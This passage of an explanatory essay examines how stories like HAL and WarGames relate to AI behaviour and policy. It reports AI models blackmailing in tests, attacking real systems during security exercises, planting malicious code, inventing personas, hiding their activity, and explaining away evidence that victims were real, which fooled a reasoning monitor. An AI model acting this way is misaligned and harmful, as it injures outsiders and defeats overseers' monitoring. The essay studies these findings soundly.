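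People who run such tests have several replies. One is that models didn't behave as if they were joining in a game. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test and sometimes that it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the first group of trials and 55.1% of the second. If the invented setting were what made the model misbehave, one might expect the opposite. (A model could still follow the pattern of a story without writing that it is in one, much as a good actor doesn't mention the camera.)

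A second reply comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Summerfield and his colleagues work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators take harmful conduct seriously even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Models also write this during real work. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined. A model willing to harm people it believes are simulated could therefore harm real people by mistake.

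These replies justify running the tests, but they don't show how often models behave this way. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and considers them harder than tests of ability because they must establish what a model *will* do given the chance.

### Security tests that reached real people

Part of the objection doesn't apply to several incidents in 2026, because they affected real people. They began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Such exercises are also invented, but these were connected to the real internet.

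In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents of this kind. An outside company had built the exercises and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the exercise and finding no way to do so. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public code library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

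In July, AI models acted against real people or organisations during one of AISI's own security exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models and counted 19 such actions across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst of these runs, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented several people to press him into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

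The exercise was to break into systems, so the models didn't come up with that idea themselves. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some runs contained an error that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### What Mythos 5 took to be real

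In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as close to accidents. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they had reached was a simulation, so the company assumed they had attacked real targets by mistake. By September, it had decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote.

To check, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, each shown only a single result from the incident, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but seldom did when that would have meant giving up.

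Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the July incident, with every outside system simulated. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the program running it periodically replaces the record of the work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 facts indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. But when it resumed work, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, even with all 16 facts. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

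The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of bad reasons for thinking he wasn't. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do. In 12%, it found the date suspicious because the year was 2026, although that was the correct year. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never let it attack a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. Every bad reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

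The phrase comes from human psychology, and Summerfield and colleagues might well object to it. But it implies that the errors will lean in one direction, which people can test. An honest but careless reader of the evidence should sometimes mistake a simulated person for a real one, and that mistake doesn't appear in these answers.

To find out how common the conduct was, the researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. The low figures for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected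 far more often that somebody was testing their alignment and may have behaved well for that reason.

### HAL and the 2026 incidents

| | HAL | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run the ship and complete the mission | Retrieve data from a practice network | Retrieve data from a practice network |
| Connections | Everything its builders installed | The internet, left on by mistake | The internet, left on deliberately |
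| View of the victims | Knows that the crew are real | Mostly wrote that the targets were simulated, though Opus 4.7 recognised a real company | Wrote, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated |
| Concealment | Lies to the crew and hides its plan | None found | Invented identities and edited earlier activity |
| Apparent motive | Disputed | Finishing the exercise | Finishing the exercise |

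In each case, somebody assigned the task and the machine pursued it further than anyone wanted. AISI points out that nobody told its agents to deceive people and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Mythos 5 also pursued instrumental goals. It needed an email address to publish its software and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to pay for a number. Bostrom would have expected this from a machine whose only goal was to complete the exercise.

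However, nobody was about to switch these models off, so the incidents are no evidence of how a model would act when threatened with shutdown, as HAL is when it refuses to open the pod bay doors. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and the version of Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon its exercise showed none of the enthusiasm that HAL professes for its mission.

The connections are the easiest part to explain and fix. HAL used what its builders had installed, whereas two of the institutions in 2026 didn't know how much their models could reach, or didn't think hard enough about it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's were connected by accident, and AISI's were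 connected on purpose. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI's security team did notice, but only because its general monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

The AISI case is closer to HAL on concealment, although Mythos 5 deceived outsiders and HAL deceives the crew it works for. There is also a parallel to *Colossus* in AISI's tests, where one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

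The greatest difference between Mythos 5 and HAL is that HAL never supposes its victim, Frank Poole, is part of an exercise. WOPR in *WarGames* is a better comparison, because it can't tell a game from a war. But WOPR has no evidence that would correct it, while Mythos 5 had plenty and explained it away. In this respect Mythos 5 resembles HAL, at least as Kubrick described HAL to Gelmis.

Bad reasoning of this kind also misleads anyone who relies on it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The officers in *WarGames* are similarly misled by screens that WOPR controls.

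### How a model could learn from HAL

During a stage called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training.

The collection includes plot summaries of *2001*, film reviews, novels about robots and many articles about the danger of AI. To predict such text well, a model has to learn what people expect of an AI in a story. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 passages in which an AI discovers a plan to shut it down, and in 700 of them it fights back. (These numbers are invented, but the ratings in *SciFi-Benchmark* suggested that the famous machines do mostly choose badly.) Given the beginning of another such passage, a good predictor should assign a 70% chance to the AI fighting back, and it can do this without wanting anything or caring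 whether it stays on.

In post-training, the model then learns that it is itself an AI. It gets so much practice as a polite assistant that the old stories hardly affect how it handles familiar requests, such as cooking questions. But in a situation that post-training never covered, it may fall back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave.

Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, such as email. They suggest that when the model was given Kyle's inbox, it treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story in a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction.

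A related test on Claude Sonnet 4, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, gives rather striking evidence that the model plays a character. It behaved much worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A machine that simply calculated how to achieve its goal should have acted the same under any name, while one that plays a character should behave better when the character is the one its developers trained. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

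The control conditions in the blackmail study don't show whether the model calculates that harm serves its goal or whether it imitates fiction. When nobody threatens the model or its goal, a model that calculates has no reason to do harm, and a model that imitates stories has no conflict to act out. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to vary the incentives and the influence of fiction separately. They could change the names and the dramatic tone while keeping the incentives the same, or change the model's training text.

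### Changing what the model has read

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of words to filter out discussion of AI and of unfriendly non-human intelligences, giving HAL as an example of what they meant to remove. The filter removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents. One model's invented documents described AIs choosing badly in difficult situations, and the other's described AIs choosing well. These documents looked like research papers,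 news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers then gave each model many short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, adapted from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents had covered some of the scenarios, while others came from textbooks and were new to all the models.

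| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most convincing. Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, and by about as much in scenarios the documents never mentioned. The effect also lasted through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

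The evidence that stories about bad AI make models behave badly is weaker. A model answering at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 51% may reflect confusion as much as a learned tendency to misbehave, and the extra documents about bad AI made no difference on the new scenarios. After post-training, the model that had read them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the simple theory that models imitate the AI they read about.

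The filtered model's fall from 45% to 31% supports the simple theory better. But the filter removed technical articles and news about AI as well as fiction like HAL's story, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. The researchers trained each kind of model only once because of the expense. The test also asked models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from running a company's email.

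### Better stories

If models pick up bad conduct from stories, developers might try giving them better ones. Tice and colleagues tried this with more than 5,000 stories based on out-of-copyright fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion, and in another version with nearly 29,000 stories about a character with good principles. Neither worked nearly as well as the plainer documents. The researchers point out that the plain documents were much closer to the test scenarios, and that most of a long story is plot and scenery.

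Kutasov and colleagues had more success by trying to influence a model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail or anything like the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced harmful conduct. Training on a larger mixture of positive stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

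They also tried about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows what they call good "mental health", such as setting boundaries, not punishing itself for mistakes and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced harmful conduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The stories narrate the character's thoughts, so they can teach reasons as well as actions.

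The two results may not conflict. Anthropic's models were larger, its stories explained the characters' decisions at length, and the researchers measured different things. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes a story work, and suspect that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. The fall to 19% came from a mixture of stories and other material, so it can't be credited entirely to the stories.

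Other training without stories worked even better. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, the rate of harmful conduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. The most efficient material was conversations in which a *user* faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and reduced the rate to about 1%. The model apparently learned from advising others how to act when it faces a dilemma itself.

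Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that needn't resemble the AIs of fiction, human beings, or earlier AI models. This is sensible guidance for a model trained on so much text about machines like HAL, provided the model applies the description to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

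By Anthropic's measurements, Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail test or others like it. But Anthropic has used the same training methods on every production model since, and Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company. A model may still be reckless in a long technical task after training has stopped it from acting like the computer in a thriller.

### Imitation as evidence

If a model blackmails someone because it has read about HAL, the blackmail is as serious as it would be for any other reason. The recipient faces the same threat, and a company that connects the model to its inbox should take the same precautions.

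But the conduct then tells us much less about the theory that capable machines will resist being switched off because of their goals. Suppose somebody gives that theory a 50% chance of being true and hears that a model has resorted to blackmail. If the model has read thousands of stories about rebellious computers, it might be 95% likely to do so if the theory is true and 85% likely if it is false. The new probability of the theory is

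0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

or 53%. Now suppose that the model had never read anything about AI, and was 80% likely to resort to blackmail if the theory is true and 10% likely if it is false. The same news would raise the probability to about 89%. In the first case, the model may only be repeating what people expected of it, so the expectation and the behaviour aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

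The training text contains the theory as well as the stories, which adds to this problem. When a model writes that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its goal, it may have worked this out, or it may be paraphrasing Omohundro. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic announced the blackmail study, because later models could have been trained on text about it.

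Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the closest so far to an AI system that hasn't learned from fictional machines like HAL, and it still made the bad choice in 31% of the covered scenarios. That isn't independent confirmation either, because the filter left in ordinary novels and newspapers, where people lie, cheat and cling to power, and a small model also gets some answers wrong by guessing.

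The 2026 incidents follow the familiar plot less closely, so they are probably better evidence that machines can pursue an assigned task too far. Few stories feature a computer that uses the date, 2026, to convince itself that a stranger doesn't exist and then attacks the stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Anthropic looked for the cause in its own training and found no single one. It found examples of biased reasoning there, but if training had been rewarding such reasoning, the examples should have become more common as training went on, and they didn't.

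## How have these stories affected public belief and policy?

Researchers have complained for years that the public gets too many of its ideas about AI from *The Terminator*. Soares, who preferred the broom in *Fantasia* as an example, told Nautilus that laypeople often imagine the Terminator films when they think of AI going wrong. The films add a hatred of people and an army of robots, but the serious arguments don't depend on either.

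Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, argued that associating AI with films did real damage. Newspapers illustrated articles about AI with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, and critics attacked film plots as if researchers had proposed them. Some attributed the plots to writers who had taken the trouble to reject them. Eden concluded that the risk comes from indifference rather than malice. He thought *2001* and *Ex Machina* showed subtler and more rational machines.

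Ten years later, the dispute was still going on. In *Forget Skynet*, an October article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, Rojas (2026) again complained that conversations about dangerous AI jump straight to *The Terminator*, and proposed HAL as the more useful warning. Like Clarke, Rojas attributes HAL's behaviour to conflicting orders.

Kubrick cut Rojas's explanation of HAL from the film, however, so Rojas has to support it with an early screenplay, and a reader who watches *2001* may come away with a different explanation. Skynet is also a less simple villain than its reputation suggests. In Rojas's summary of *Terminator 2*, it attacks after frightened people try to shut it down, which is roughly what HAL does. And for some questions, robot armies are the right thing to picture. People who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human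 decision, are worried about machines built to kill.

Soares, Eden and Rojas all assume that the choice of film affects what people believe. That is plausible, but none of them tested it. One way to do so would be to show *2001* to one group and *The Terminator* to another, then ask both about AI.

### Experiments on fiction and belief

Psychologists have found that readers can pick up false facts from fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then tested their general knowledge. The readers drew on the stories for both right and wrong answers, and rereading a story strengthened the effect. They knew they were using the stories, yet they also became more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were wrong.

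Warnings don't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), telling students that the stories contained errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Another method in the study reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that false statements in stories misled readers just as much when they had already known the correct facts as when they hadn't, even if they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence.

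These experiments support Yudkowsky's suspicion that knowing a story is invented isn't enough to stop it influencing what readers believe. But they tested general-knowledge facts. Readers may be more careful with a disputed prediction, such as "a capable machine will resist being switched off", than with a passing remark about geography.

Research on persuasion addresses the question more directly. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) comb  ines 77 experiments on films, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the experiments, some people watched or heard a story and others got either nothing or something unrelated. On average, the story moved people towards its message by 0.236 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). If the answers follow a bell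 curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The average hides a large difference between settings:

| Setting | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
| Online | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 |
| Field | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |

The field experiments most resemble ordinary viewing, and their average effect is about a third of the laboratory one and could be zero. But stories made purely to entertain persuaded people about as well as those designed to persuade (0.241 against 0.233), so Kubrick's work could still have persuaded viewers even though he wasn't interested in delivering a message.

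Earlier reviews also found modest effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, across 37 studies and 7,376 people. That correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in those beliefs. For stories about health, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reported a correlation of only 0.063.

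A story may be no more persuasive than a plain message containing the same information. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experiments that compared the two, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. That seems right for AI, since far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Omohundro. However, most of the experiments concerned prejudice or health, and a drama about vaccination gives viewers a much clearer recommendation to follow than *2001* does.

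### Killer robots

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on science fiction and autonomous weapons, which they summarised for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with murderous robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

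The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made the heaviest viewers even more opposed. Carpenter had earlier found that the phrase didn't raise support for a ban, though it seemed to affect how the press covered the campaign. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

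This is good evidence against the accusation that a frightening name created the opposition, but weaker evidence that the films had no influence. Young and Carpenter randomly chose who was reminded of *The Terminator*, but they couldn't find a comparable group of Americans who had grown up without it. If decades of films had already made everyone a little more afraid of armed robots, one more reminder might well add nothing. The result for heavy viewers of science fiction doesn't settle the question either, because people who choose to watch a lot of it may differ from others in many ways, including what they think of weapons.

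### What people hope and fear

In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published *Scary Robots*, a representative survey of the British public. They asked respondents about eight familiar ideas about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey showed that people were anxious about ideas common in fiction, such as machines rising up against humanity, but it couldn't show that fiction had caused the anxiety.

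Interviews can at least show what people mention when they talk about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–2022 and 30 in 2024–2025, after ChatGPT's release. None was studying a technical subject, and only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, seven had referred to it.

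Vicsek and Pinter asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they expected. For the worst imaginable future, many described a war with robots or just named a film, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" But few expected anything like this to happen, or thought it might in 100 or 200 years. Most thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem, while six considered it entirely unrealistic and two highly realistic. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more optimistic about AI.

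Participants found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare and for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, but most couldn't say much about how such a society would work. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of stories about AI going well. The method may exaggerate the difference, because people asked to invent a "very negative future" on the spot are likely to borrow from films, and disasters are generally easier to describe than contentment.

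The comparison between the two groups suggests that films influence people's views of AI less when they have other experience to draw on. In 2021 and 2022, some students' only experience of AI was an assistant such as Siri. The later group had used ChatGPT and similar tools, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. This fits a May 2026 paper by Marsh and others, listed by Duke University, which reports that people use memories of fiction to imagine situations they have never experienced. Since few people have been threatened by a machine that resisted being switched off, HAL may continue to influence how people imagine that situation for longer. Each group had 30 students, all from one city, so the change is only suggestive.

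### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

A story can affect policy without changing public opinion if someone with power over policy sees it. The usual example is *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had served hors d'oeuvres to Ronald and Nancy Reagan at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls arranging through Mrs Reagan for the president to see the film at Camp David.

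President Reagan saw the film *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that Mrs Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking whether it could really happen. Four days later, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same question. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

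In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. Kaplan writes that the president's question set off the memos and meetings that led to it. The link is plausible, since he reports that the official who supplied Vessey's answer, Donald Latham, was later in charge of drafting the directive.

Government papers confirm the timing but don't show that *WarGames* prompted the policy change. A CIA routing note attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) records that a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan asked his question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA). The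 note describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change, which is what one would expect if the officials were thinking of *WarGames*.

But they had other reasons to make the policy. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), explains that computing and telecommunications were merging and that foreign governments were already exploiting both. It doesn't mention the film, although a presidential directive presumably wouldn't. In October 1983, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also called for a comprehensive policy. The report came too late to explain why the group started work, but it makes it more likely that some directive would eventually have followed without the film. The film probably hastened the policy and may have led it to cover computers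 sooner.

The directive put the director of the NSA in charge of securing government systems and had the agency advise private companies. This alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who didn't want an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers. MEL Magazine states that the committee the directive called for never formed because of such concerns. At least part of the new structure did operate, since its Systems Security Steering Group issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave a civilian agency responsibility for standards on unclassified federal systems. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) confirms that President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990.

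*WarGames* may have had a more lasting effect in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in the oral history that committees watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and that people there described it as realistic about the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which was still the main American law against hacking when he spoke.

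All of this concerned the teenager's hacking rather than the computer. Lasker says he and his co-writer wanted to convey that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and that the general in charge of NORAD told them he agreed. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the film's hero was mainly based, believes the government put more humans in the loop as a result. He offers no document to support this, and the published text of Reagan's directive covers interception and unauthorised access, not who decides to launch. Policymakers in Washington took the film as a warning about break-ins, which had an obvious culprit and could be made a crime.

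### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. According to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried that day, he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In its opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

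Two days later, Fortune published its own article saying that the film had "helped inspire" the order. Military.com went further with the headline *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security After Watching Newest 'Mission: Impossible' Movie* (2023). Reed had said neither. His remark implies that Biden was already worried, and he gave other reasons for the worry, including fake images of the president and software that clones people's voices. Scientists had also briefed Biden on what AI could do for physics and weather forecasting. Popverse, an entertainment site, liked the idea of Tom Cruise influencing the White House but noted that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film.

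Reed's account shows that Biden watched the film and found it alarming, but it doesn't show that the film changed any part of the order. The evidence for Reagan is somewhat stronger, because a question led to an answer and then a working group. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### Making risks discussable, and crowding them out

*WarGames* best supports the view that stories help people discuss a danger they would otherwise ignore. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had spent years warning the Defense Department about intruders, with little success. He then advised the film's writers, telling them that officers left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. His warning finally reached the Pentagon's leaders through a president who had seen the film. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in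 Hollywood, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He has found other scientists who advised on films for the same purpose, including some who hoped *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* would stop people giggling at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth.

This was a good use of fiction because Reagan asked whether the story was true and Vessey went to find out. Without that step, people may leave a film with a vivid idea and not know whether it is right. In an experiment by Markus Appel and three colleagues, people who watched a full-length film about a humanoid robot had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterward than people who watched a different film. That would help start a discussion, but a clear idea can still be wrong, like the false answers that Marsh's readers took from their stories.

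Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like science fiction, and Eden had seen critics do this. Someone who hears that a model tried to avoid being replaced may think of HAL and conclude that films have influenced the researchers too much. The resemblance to HAL is a poor reason to either reject or accept the finding.

The opposite worry is that stories about killer machines draw attention away from less dramatic problems, such as a program that unfairly turns down loan applications. Vicsek and Pinter share this worry because their students' nightmares were mostly about uprisings far in the future, and people tend to do less about dangers that seem remote. Yet the students who had used AI did raise misinformation and unfairness, even though they had seen the same films.

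In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The alarming headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is less informative about films, because participants read headlines for seconds, while Skynet has been famous for forty years.

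It also leaves open what happens in government, where time is limited. A committee with ten days of hearings can't spend three of them on rogue machines without taking those days from something else. Whatever Biden thought of the Entity, his order wasn't an example of this, because it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.
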